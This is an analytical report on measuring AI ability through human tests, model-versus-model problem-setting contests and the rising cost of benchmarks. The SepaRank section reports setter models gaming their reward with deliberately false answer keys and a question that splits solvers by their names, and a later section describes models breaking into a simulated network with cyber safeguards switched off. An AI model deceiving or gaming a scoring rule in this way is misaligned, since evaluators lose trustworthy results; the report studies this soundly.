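*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts that these details matter when comparing models but denies that they change the main conclusion. Even with nearly all the advantages Tao lists, 99.99% of secondary school students would still almost always score zero. AI systems can also run many attempts in parallel in real use, so there is no reason to disallow it.

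Both points are right, because they concern different solvers. Extra time and help can turn a near miss into a success, but they do little for someone whose ability is far below the problem's difficulty. A solver who earns a gold-level score therefore has considerable ability, whatever the rules were. Tao's warning applies to comparing the model with the contestants, where a few points decide the medal.

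### A test that engineers and models both took

Tao's alternative Olympiads are hypothetical, but Hume had real results from Anthropic's take-home test for engineers, which both people and AI models worked on for different lengths of time.

In November 2023 the company was acquiring large clusters of AI chips and had too few engineers who could make programs run fast on them. Hume appealed for applicants on Twitter, got more good ones than the company could interview, and spent two weeks designing a test. Candidates received a simulated chip and a slow program for it, and had to rewrite the program to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. In the original version, they first had to fix a bug in the program. The chip could carry out several operations in each cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once, but only if candidates wrote the program to use these features.

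Hume wanted a task that didn't depend on a single insight and offered more possible improvements than even strong candidates could make in four hours. That seemed long enough for someone to get stuck on a bug and recover. Candidates could use AI tools, as they would on the job, because Hume expected AI to struggle to complete such a long task alone.

Roughly 1,000 candidates took the four-hour test. Many enjoyed it and kept working after the time was up, and the best of these wrote small compilers, programs that optimised the code for them. But by May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the candidates within the four hours.

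Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a new version of the test there. He also cut the time limit to two hours to speed up hiring, not to make the test harder. Applicants had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks.

The shorter limit probably still favoured the models. People typically spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If that takes an hour under either limit, cutting the test from four hours to two reduces the time left for improvements from three hours to one. Claude lost much less, because it works so fast that Hume doubted whether a person trying to steer it could keep up. The new version also had different starting code, so nobody can tell how much of the later change was due to the limit.

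Claude Opus 4.5 passed the new version in under an hour. It then stopped, concluding that the chip's memory couldn't supply data any faster. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion, although a trick gets around the problem. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and it eventually found the trick. (A hint like this is one of the changes on Tao's list.) By the end of the two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

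Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. Hume feared that candidates would spend the two hours trying to understand what Claude had done, and that their best strategy might be to watch Claude work.

Hume next tried a new problem based on one of his trickiest optimisations at Anthropic, which involved rearranging a table of numbers inside a chip. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganising the whole calculation instead. Hume changed the problem to rule that out, and the model at first failed to find the best solution, but found it when given more time to think. Many engineers have struggled with this kind of rearrangement, so the model's training data probably contained plenty of relevant examples.

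Hume therefore turned to something less familiar, programming games such as *Shenzhen I/O*, in which players write programs for tiny chips that hold about ten instructions each. In the new test, candidates try to solve puzzles of this kind with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues with less practice than Hume could still beat it on the rest. Hume left out any tools for seeing what a program is doing, so candidates have to build their own or ask a model to do it. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work, but the puzzles look much less like the job than the original test did.

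Anthropic published the original test in January 2026 for anyone to try without a time limit, because the fastest program written by a person was still well ahead of Claude's best. In the earlier example the faster solver led under every limit, so something else must explain why people could do worse than Claude in two hours but better with more time. This would happen if the fast solver sometimes got permanently stuck. Suppose it takes a median of 20 minutes on four-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest, while a slower solver takes a median of 60 minutes and eventually solves them all. If their times vary as before, the fast solver will have solved 56% of the problems after 30 minutes, and the slow one 19%. After two hours they are almost level, at 79% and 81%. After eight hours the slow solver has solved more than 99%, and the fast one 80%.

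The published cycle counts show how much results have improved with more time and newer models. According to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the test, the two-hour version started at 18,532 cycles. The later results in the table come from Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes a public leaderboard for the released test.

| Solver | Working time | Clock cycles | Source |
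|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Best human result | 2 hours | About 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with an improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
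| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

Given nearly six times as long, Opus 4.5 saved only another 6% of the cycles. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, saved 29% with sixteen times as long, though in the longer run it also worked in repeated rounds instead of a single attempt. Fable 5 needed only four hours to get 27% below the best result Opus 4.5 reached in many hours. On this task, a better model helped more than a great deal of extra time. The leaderboard's figures come from single runs, and Paradigm warns that other people may not be able to reproduce them.

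Fable 5 may also have ended the human lead. Hume called the fastest human program substantially better than anything Claude had achieved but gave no cycle count for it, so it can't be compared directly with 999 cycles. The leaderboard probably won't show whether the lead has ended, because its published rules don't bar people from using AI. Entrants can also submit up to ten times a day and only their best result counts, much as the team leader in Tao's example submits only the best of six solutions.

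## AI models that set problems for each other

The engineers and models who took Anthropic's test did not have to write one. A contest in which both sides set and solve problems allows a more direct comparison of the two skills, and Italian mathematicians once held such contests. In 1535 the Venetian Antonio Maria Fior and the arithmetic teacher Niccolò Tartaglia each wrote thirty problems for the other. They sealed the lists, left them with a notary and agreed on forty or fifty days to solve them, according to MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*. The loser owed a lavish dinner at a tavern for each unsolved problem, according to History News Network.

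Fior had a secret. His teacher had found out how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q but hadn't published the method. All of Fior's problems were of this type, while Tartaglia's thirty covered different questions in algebra and geometry, as Katscher, in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*, explains. Such an equation takes almost no work to set. The setter picks x = 2 and p = 6 and calculates that q = 8 + 12 = 20. For x³ + 6x = 20, the secret method gives

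x = ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2.

(A solver could find this answer by trying small numbers, so a careful setter would choose a less obvious one.)

Tartaglia discovered the method for himself shortly before the deadline. He then solved all thirty problems within two hours and won easily, according to *Cardano v Tartaglia* (2013). Fior's problems were hard only because they required this method, so they all became easy once Tartaglia had found it.

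Three experiments from 2026 apply the same idea to language models.

### Puzzles that check their own answers

Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, had models challenge each other with puzzles in the programming language Python. The setter writes a short program that takes a value x and returns true or false, and the solver has to find an x for which it returns true. Running the program checks the answer, so nobody has to judge it.

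The setter also has to supply a value that works. If that value fails, the solver wins the round without doing anything. If it works and the solver can't find a working value, the setter wins. If both succeed, the round is a draw. The solver's value doesn't have to match the setter's. The models swap roles after each round. Both can see the earlier puzzles and results, so a setter can adjust to its opponent.

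Each of the 18 models played every other model six times, going first in half of the duels. That made 918 duels of 14 rounds, or 12,852 puzzles. The tournament cost about $2,400 in usage fees, or roughly 18 cents to write and attempt each puzzle. Humanity's Last Exam paid $200 in prizes for each public question. The tournament and the exam ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

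The table shows how some of the models did. The last three columns cover the 714 puzzles that each model set.

| Model | Valid puzzles it solved | Its own answer was wrong | Opponent solved its puzzle | Opponent failed (setter wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 33.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 52.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 24.1% | 9.5% |
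| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 95.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 0.1% |
| All 18 models | 77.4% | 28.2% | 55.6% | 16.3% |

### Is setting harder than solving?

Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. The table seems to support this. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 38.2% of its rounds as setter. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% and won 1.8%.

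But this gap doesn't show that setting puzzles is harder than solving them, because the scoring rule would produce a gap like it anyway. A setter wins only when a solver fails, so if solvers get 77.4% of the valid puzzles right, setters can win with only the other 22.6%. If all 18 models became better at solving, their results as setters would get worse, even if they set the same puzzles.

The gap for a single model is no better as evidence, because its two percentages depend on different things. GPT-5.5's result as a solver depends on the puzzles that the other 17 models wrote, many of which were easy, while its result as a setter depends on how good those models are at solving. They failed 42% of GPT-5.5's valid puzzles, compared with 24% of all the valid puzzles they faced, so GPT-5.5 was a much better setter than most. It ranked second of the 18 in both roles, and Haiku ranked 15th as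 a solver and 16th as a setter, so neither was noticeably worse at setting than at solving relative to the other models.

Some of the evidence survives this objection. The setter's own answer was wrong in 28.2% of the puzzles, a figure that doesn't depend on how good the opponent was. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117, and gave 123,456 as its answer. The fifth power of 123,456 actually leaves a remainder of 995,348. DeepSeek had started from the answer and calculated the remainder, which takes only three multiplications and some division, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

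This kind of failure reflects a setter's arithmetic as much as its skill at inventing puzzles. Under the instructions, setters could not run their programs before submitting them, and a single test run would have exposed the mistake. A fairer comparison of setting and solving would let setters test their puzzles first, as people who write programming contests do.

Running the same model with less reasoning gives more convincing evidence. At low effort, GPT-5.5 wrote only 13% as much text over the tournament. It still solved 89.3% of valid puzzles, down from 97.6%, but its wins as a setter fell from 38.2% to 9.5%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers to its own puzzles, which rose from 9.7% to 66.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 also got worse, but by less. At low effort, it solved 85.5% instead of 92.0%, and its wrong answers as a setter rose from 4.9% to 17.5%. For these two models at least, writing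 a puzzle with a correct answer seems to need more reasoning than solving a typical puzzle from the other models.

The models also tried to solve their own valid puzzles again, this time without their notes, and solved 90.0% of them. GPT-5.4 solved only 82.8% of its own puzzles, although it had solved 98.9% of the other models' puzzles, so its own were harder for it than theirs.

This second attempt is a useful check on the best setters, because many of their puzzles relied on ciphers and on hash functions, which scramble data in a way meant to be hard to reverse. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography. A setter could use these tools to hide an answer it couldn't find itself, which was also the objection to factoring puzzles. But GPT-5.5 solved 96.0% of its valid puzzles without its notes, while its opponents solved 57.7%. Hiding answers in this way therefore explains little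 of the puzzles' difficulty, although a model may be unusually good at rediscovering its own tricks.

A setter can't make a problem hard by hiding a fact that the solver already knows. GPT-5.5 disguised the first entry in Bitcoin's public ledger as a puzzle and asked for a number that could take over four billion guesses to find without prior knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled the number, 2,083,236,893, from memory. Fior's problems would have had the same weakness if his teacher had published the method for solving them.

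Setters got better at beating their opponents as a duel went on. Solvers got 84% of the valid puzzles right in the first round and 74% in the last. But the share of puzzles for which the setter's own answer was wrong rose from 22.5% to 27.7%, so some of the attempts to set harder puzzles failed.

### Problems made harder in stages

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems instead of programs. Each of 19 models wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics, and tried to solve the other models' problems. The Rasch model estimated each solver's ability and each problem's difficulty from the results, and a setter's rating was the average difficulty of its problems.

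To create each problem, a model first writes itself instructions for making a hard one in the given area. It then follows those instructions to produce a problem and an answer. Finally, it rewrites the problem one or more times to make it harder.

Even after all this, every solver got the same 39% of the valid problems right. Those problems may have taken a model several attempts to write, but they don't help tell one solver from another.

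Models that are better at solving problems tend to be better at setting them, but there are exceptions. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best setter by a wide margin, and other models solved only 62.9% of its problems on average. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as a setter. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between solver and setter ratings is about 0.6, compared with 0.81 in The Token Games.

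Good setters tended to hide how a problem works. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of specialist terms, which 89% of the models solved because the method was fairly standard once they recognised it. Only 58% solved another of its problems, which asked how many ways there are to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided shape red, blue and green under a few simple conditions, counting rotations and reflections as the same.

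To test what the extra stages contribute, Xu and colleagues had four of the strongest setters write problems using one, two or all three stages. Each result below comes from 432 attempts to solve a problem.

| How the setter wrote the problems | Solvers' errors | Errors when solvers could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in one step | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| After writing instructions to itself | 9.5% | 6.9% |
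| After also making the problems harder | 25.0% | 21.1% |

The full process made errors almost five times as common. This is unusually direct evidence that a setter can make problems harder by putting in more effort, because the models were the same and only the way of writing problems changed.

Running code helped solvers most on the simplest problems. It removed 41% of their errors on problems written in one step, but only 16% on those that had gone through all three steps. The rewriting therefore did more than add longer calculations, which code could have done for the solver.

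Letting the setters run code as well made no clear difference. Solvers then made 84 errors, compared with 91 when only they could run code. (Xu and colleagues give the error rate as 21.8%, but 84 out of 432 is 19.4%.)

A setter could instead write many problems quickly and keep the hardest. Suppose each stage takes one call to the model, and every call uses the same compute. The setter could then write three problems in one step each, using the same compute as taking one problem through all three stages. If every error fell on the hardest third, keeping only that third would raise the error rate from 5.1% to 15.3%. That is still well short of 25.0%, and the setter would also need trial runs to find the hardest problems. Rewriting a problem therefore seems more efficient than searching for a hard one, at least at this scale. The advantage could disappear with several rounds of rewriting, since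 at five calls per problem, selection could reach at most 25.5%.

The stages are only a rough measure of effort, because Xu and colleagues don't report how much text or money each stage used. The experiment also doesn't show how long the gains would continue. A tenth rewrite might add little, or might produce a problem that is hard only because it no longer makes sense.

Extra reasoning within each stage seems to matter less in MathDuels than in The Token Games. Four models took part at both high and low effort. At low effort, GPT-5.4's rating was 310 points lower as a solver and 158 lower as a setter, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 680 and 175 lower. The two ratings have different spreads, so these drops aren't strictly comparable. But low-effort Gemini 3 Flash ranked last as a solver and eighth as a setter, which would be surprising if setting always needed more thought.

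The rules probably explain much of the contrast. In The Token Games, a setter loses the round if its own answer is wrong. In MathDuels, another model can correct the answer, and the setter still gets some credit. Careful reasoning therefore matters more in The Token Games, where the setter needs it to get the answer right as well as to make the puzzle hard.

The newest models in MathDuels, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also wrote more problems that the best older models couldn't solve. Of their problems, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three best solvers among the older models, compared with 8.0% of the problems by all other models. Xu and colleagues count 275 problems by these two models, although each wrote only 30 for the main experiment, so it isn't clear which problems the comparison covers.

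### Rewarding disagreement

The Token Games and MathDuels both need a way to decide which answers are right, so they leave out many interesting questions. SepaRank, another protocol from 2026, is meant to work without knowing the right answers. A setter asks a yes-or-no question and privately commits to an answer, which becomes the key whether or not it is true. Several solvers then each estimate the probability that the key is "yes".

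The setter's reward is the variance of the solvers' probabilities. If five solvers answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the reward is 0.126, but if all five answer 0.5, it is zero. The setter therefore gets no reward for a question that every solver can easily answer, or for one about a secret if all the solvers give the same uncertain answer.

Solvers lose points according to a rule called the Brier score:

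loss = (p − a)²,

where p is the probability they gave and a is 1 if the key is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A solver who says 0.9 loses 0.01 if the key is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". Saying 0.5 always costs 0.25. GPT-4o mini lost 0.388 on average, so it would have done better by answering 0.5 every time. A setter can profit from a weak solver like this, because a confident wrong answer creates disagreement.

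The designers ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models, using five solvers for each question. In one version, the setters asked questions in ordinary language, such as whether the Canadian city of Windsor is south of Detroit (it is). In the other, they wrote a short program, and the solvers had to predict whether it would return 0 or 1. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions.

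The models' scores in SepaRank correlated 0.94 with their average scores on other benchmarks. With only 11 models, including one as weak as GPT-4o mini, a high correlation is easier to get than among models of similar ability.

A setter could write up to 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, which is about twelve times the solver's limit of 8,192. The main games ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so setters may have stopped long before 100,000. The designers report no comparison with equal limits, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the setters' higher limit.

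A larger allowance may not help much in the program version, because neither side could run code. A program could easily perform more steps within its two-second limit than a solver could trace in 8,192 tokens, but without a shortcut, the setter couldn't reliably work out the result either.

An easier way to create disagreement is to bundle many statements into one question. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of twenty independent statements, and another is 90% sure of each. They barely disagree about any single statement, but if the setter asks whether all twenty are true, the first should answer 82% and the second 12%. The designers recognised this possibility and argue that bundling may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, though none of the models tried it.

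The setters found less legitimate ways to divide the solvers. One question was "Is your player name one of the following five names?" The correct answer depends on the solver's name, so such a question can divide solvers perfectly without measuring their ability.

False keys also seem to help setters. In the program version, 13% of the keys didn't match what the program returned, and setters earned 2.4 times as much on average from those questions as from the rest. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest setter and sometimes alternated true and false keys for the same kind of question. The designers suggest that a false key may separate solvers who work out the program's result from those who expect a trick.

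The 2.4-fold difference doesn't prove that lying raises a setter's reward, though. The reward depends only on the solvers' probabilities, which they give before they see the key, so a false key can't affect it directly. It can only make solvers more suspicious of that setter in later rounds, or reflect a habit they have already noticed. Some of the false keys may also be honest mistakes. When a program is hard to follow, its setter is more likely to get the answer wrong and solvers are more likely to disagree, so false keys and divided solvers would occur together even if no model ever lied. To separate these explanations, the designers would have to give solvers the same programs with true and false keys.

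Solvers reacted to dishonest setters. After one setter asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer, Qwen 3.7-Max decided to answer 0.5 to that setter's next question, whatever it was about. If every solver does that, the setter gains nothing. Other solvers ignored the facts and predicted a setter's answer key from its past behaviour. A model can therefore do well in SepaRank by understanding its opponents. The designers consider this part of intelligence, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of how well a model answers questions.

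### How often the problems are sound

How often a model-written problem is faulty depends heavily on what counts as a fault. The setter's answer was wrong for 28.2% of the puzzles in The Token Games and 13% of the programs in SepaRank. MathDuels excluded only 11 of its 570 problems (1.9%), but that figure covers only problems without a clear, unique answer. When a problem made sense but its answer key was wrong, Xu and colleagues corrected the key and kept the problem.

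Kimi K2.5 wrote one of these. It asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing seats at a round table for twelve so that at least two empty seats separate any two people. There is one way to seat nobody, 12 ways to seat one person, 42 to seat two, 40 to seat three and 3 to seat four, for a total of 98. Kimi's answer key gave 199, although most of the other models got the right answer, so a model can evidently write a good problem without being able to solve it.

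MathDuels uses GPT-5.4 to catch such errors. Whenever at least one solver's answer differs from the key, GPT-5.4 reviews the problem and the different answers, then decides whether the problem is valid and which answer to treat as correct. Xu and colleagues repeated this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 414 problems. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time and chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept. In the two cases where their answers differed, each model was wrong once, and both reached the right answer by majority vote when run again.

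This is reassuring for most of the problems, but less so for the hardest ones. GPT-5.4 can only choose among answers that other models have given, so it has no right answer to pick if they are all wrong. It is also a competitor in the contest it judges. If two models share a misconception, their agreement doesn't show that their answer is right. An independent check by mathematicians would be most useful on the problems that nearly all the models failed, because those have a large effect on the setters' ratings.

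The Token Games avoids these difficulties because the program decides what counts as correct. But a valid puzzle can still be much easier than the setter's own solution suggests. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote one about a number that a certain cipher leaves unchanged. Its own answer had twelve digits, but GPT-5.5 found that 1 also works. A solver can also fail a puzzle after finding the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 found exactly the intended answer to one puzzle but put formatting marks around it, so the setter got the point.

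Most earlier systems used model-written problems for training, as Henniger and Poesia note. Absolute Zero, from 2025, trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen on programming puzzles that it wrote for itself. Other systems propose mathematical conjectures and then try to prove them in a formal language, so a computer can check the proofs. Faulty problems do less harm in training than in a test. A bad training problem is only one poor example among many, while a wrong answer key in a test takes a mark from every solver that gets the problem right.

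A problem-writer in training also needs a different reward from a setter in a duel. In The Token Games, the setter gets full credit for a valid puzzle that its opponent has no chance of solving. But a solver that learns from its successes learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and little from one it always solves. One sensible rule is to reward the writer with the share of the solver's attempts that fail, or with nothing if they all fail. With ten attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.9, and one solved five times earns 0.5. A problem with no valid answer earns zero, so the writer has no reason to produce one. But a sound problem just beyond the solver's reach also earns zero.

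## Whether question-setters can stay ahead of the systems they test

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful for comparing models as they improve. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI testing, examined 60 tests of language models and found high or very high saturation in 29, with the best models' scores too close together to rank.

In principle, setters can always respond with harder questions. This assumes that they can outspend solvers, that extra spending makes questions harder, that they can find the right answers, and that solvers haven't already seen the questions.

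### Outspending the solver

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or "range", for testing how well AI models can hack. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 attempts it finished, at a median cost of $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

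The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company. But the network was a hard test for slightly older models, since GPT-5.6 Sol, also without safeguards, failed every attempt.

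Even if one person had built the network for $10,000 a month, which is surely too low, it would have cost $50,000, enough for 297 solutions at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The institute spent many times more on this question than the solver did, and the solver still solved it.

But the $168 covers only the computing for one attempt. OpenAI also paid to train the model, and it can spread that cost over everything the model does, much as a setter spreads the cost of a question over everyone who attempts it. So a setter who wants to stay ahead by spending more is competing with the training budget.

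Setters are also short of time. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network in April, and the institute built its harder networks, including Zero Energy, after that. Zero Energy took five months to build, so it can't have been ready for much more than two months before GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in November.

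Once one model has solved a problem, the cost of solving it usually keeps falling. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, found that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, the $168 solution would cost between 19 cents and $19 a year later. Cottier isn't sure the decline will continue at this pace.

Running the tests is getting more expensive. Candidates in a school exam supply their own time, but whoever tests an AI model usually pays for its computing, so a setter who makes a question harder by demanding more work pays for the extra work at every attempt. Models also tend to do better when more money is spent on running them, so an evaluator who wants to know what models will be able to do cheaply next year has to pay for expensive runs now. Cottier thinks doing this thoroughly could cost millions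 of dollars a year.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because AI agents are unreliable. On one test of customer-service tasks, the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts.

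Evaluators could cut the computing for one large collection of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because most of the questions added little information. For tests of agents, which work through a long series of steps on each task, they could cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

Finding out how hard a task is for people also costs money. The research organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. By the time the attempts were finished, models might already have saturated the test.

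### What more money buys

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that useful questions become more and more expensive as models improve. In their model, c is the capability of the best AI systems and θ is the difficulty of a question, on the same scale. The question's power to tell those systems apart is

power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

φ is highest when θ equals c, so a question is most useful when it is neither too easy nor too hard. The exposure z, from 0 to 1, measures how well developers or their models already know what to expect because they have seen the question or trained on similar ones.

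Esposito and Zhang don't specify φ, but a natural choice under the Rasch formula is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. This product is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty. If the models improve by two units, they answer correctly 88% of the time and the product drops to 0.105. After another two units, they succeed 98% of the time and it drops to 0.018. The setter then needs about 14 old questions to learn as much as from one new question matched to the models' ability.

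Adding more old questions no longer helps to compare models once errors in the answer key outweigh the remaining differences between them. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test from 2020, contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model that answers correctly can't score much more than 93%.

So setters need new questions whose difficulty, θ, is close to c. Esposito and Zhang write C(θ) for the lowest cost of producing a question of difficulty θ, so each useful new question costs about C(c). They assume that C rises with difficulty at an increasing rate (C′ > 0 and C″ > 0), because the hardest questions need very rare experts, and a larger number of ordinary question writers can't replace them.

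Suppose a useful question costs $1,000 when capability, c, is 0, and the price doubles with each unit of capability. The first unit adds $1,000 to the price, and the fifth adds $16,000.

The accelerating cost is an assumption of the model. As evidence for it, Esposito and Zhang use pay records for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI. Most earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

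This supports the claim that harder questions cost more, but comparing the two ends can't show whether costs accelerate in between. The extra pay is also modest, so if useful questions do become many times more expensive, it will probably be because each one takes many more hours or most drafts fail. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company benefits if AI developers believe that expert judgement is scarce.

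Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who develop tests at Epoch AI, accept that costs are rising, but they expect good tests to become more valuable too, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. Burnham suggests measuring spending on tests as a share of AI companies' revenue.

Whether setters can keep up then depends on whether revenue grows faster than the cost of a useful question. Suppose the cost doubles every year while revenue triples. After five years, a question costs 32 times as much, but revenue is 243 times as high, so the same number of new questions takes up 13% of the share of revenue it did at the start. If the cost quadruples every year instead, that share grows more than fourfold. C can accelerate in both cases, so Esposito and Zhang's assumption doesn't determine whether setters can keep up.

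Somebody also has to be willing to pay for the tests. Regulators, customers and rival companies can all use a test's results, but its maker may earn little from them. Suppose that spending I thousand dollars on a test produces a total benefit of 200√I thousand dollars. The best amount to spend is then $10 million, which produces a benefit of $20 million. A company that captures only a quarter of the benefit would do best to spend $625,000. Esposito and Zhang prove that in general such a company spends too little, though the size of the shortfall depends on the numbers. Adamczewski replies that if every other test were saturated, the one team with a working test would be in enormous demand.

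More money doesn't always speed up the work. Several people can write questions at once, but some steps have to happen in order. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools let him build a test twice as fast. Burnham recommends trying a few sample questions early, so that a setter doesn't spend six months on a test that models can already pass.

A setter can also look for tasks that other people have already made hard. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode, a model gets the documentation for an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The programs could in principle range from ten lines of code to tens of millions. The largest took teams of programmers years to write, but a setter can reuse that work with little effort, and the original program can serve as the answer key.

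Even this was less secure than Adamczewski had hoped, because models saturated many of the early tasks before the test was ready. When he discussed the test with Burnham, the best models could reproduce a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They hadn't reproduced the hardest programs, of roughly 100,000 lines, but his best guess was that they would with a larger budget.

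Setters may also misjudge which questions are hard for models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives results for hacking challenges on real software and hardware, which Irregular grades as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so unless the differences were due to chance, the grades were a poor guide to difficulty for these models. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the setters were still ahead at that level.

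Burnham points out that even a test that models pass as soon as it comes out shows what they can do, which people may not have known when work on the test began. Results from short-lived tests can also be used together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine results from many tests on a single scale. This lets researchers follow progress after individual tests saturate, but someone still has to keep adding harder tests at the top of the scale.

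### Knowing the right answer

The errors in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath cast doubt on whether setters can keep supplying reliable answer keys. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose doing without a trusted key. In their method, *critique-resilient benchmarking*, an answer counts as correct unless a critic can point to a specific error that a judge can check.

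Suppose a long argument depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic only has to point out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can check this without following the rest of the argument.

One model writes a question and its own answer, and a second model may challenge either. If a challenge succeeds, the question is dropped, which discourages setters from asking questions they can't answer. Otherwise the second model submits its own answer, and the setter must accept it or identify an error. They can argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each. The other models then vote, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.

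Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, 352 in all, and the other seven attempted it, which produced 2,464 answers. The experiments cost about $2,300 in fees and took 90 hours of work by people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. That is about 15 minutes of human work per question, compared with more than 40 hours for a CritPt problem.

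The resulting ranking of solvers was similar to their rankings on three mathematics contests, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the right order. The experiment doesn't show that the method can separate models of nearly equal ability, which is the main thing a saturated test fails to do.

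GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, but its verdicts as a judge matched the human ones 93% of the time, as often as Opus 4.5's did. This suggests that a judge can be much weaker than the models it judges. People would need that to be true if they could no longer follow the models' work. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 61 cases, so the comparison is probably small. The human judges were also free to use language models, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models' verdicts.

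A judge can only rule on errors that a critic finds. Suppose a solver gets 80 out of 100 questions right. It scores 85% if the critic exposes 15 of the 20 wrong answers, but 95% if a weaker critic exposes only five. Missed errors therefore inflate scores, most of all on the hardest questions, where errors are easiest to miss. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that future critics may find errors that current critics miss.

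The method also needs errors that a judge can check separately. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these, but an essay can be unconvincing without containing any particular mistake.

### Keeping the question unseen

Reusing a question spreads the cost of setting it over more attempts, but each use risks leaking it. Suppose a set of questions costs $100,000, and after each round of testing there is a 10% chance that the questions end up in models' training data. Only the results from before the leak are sound.

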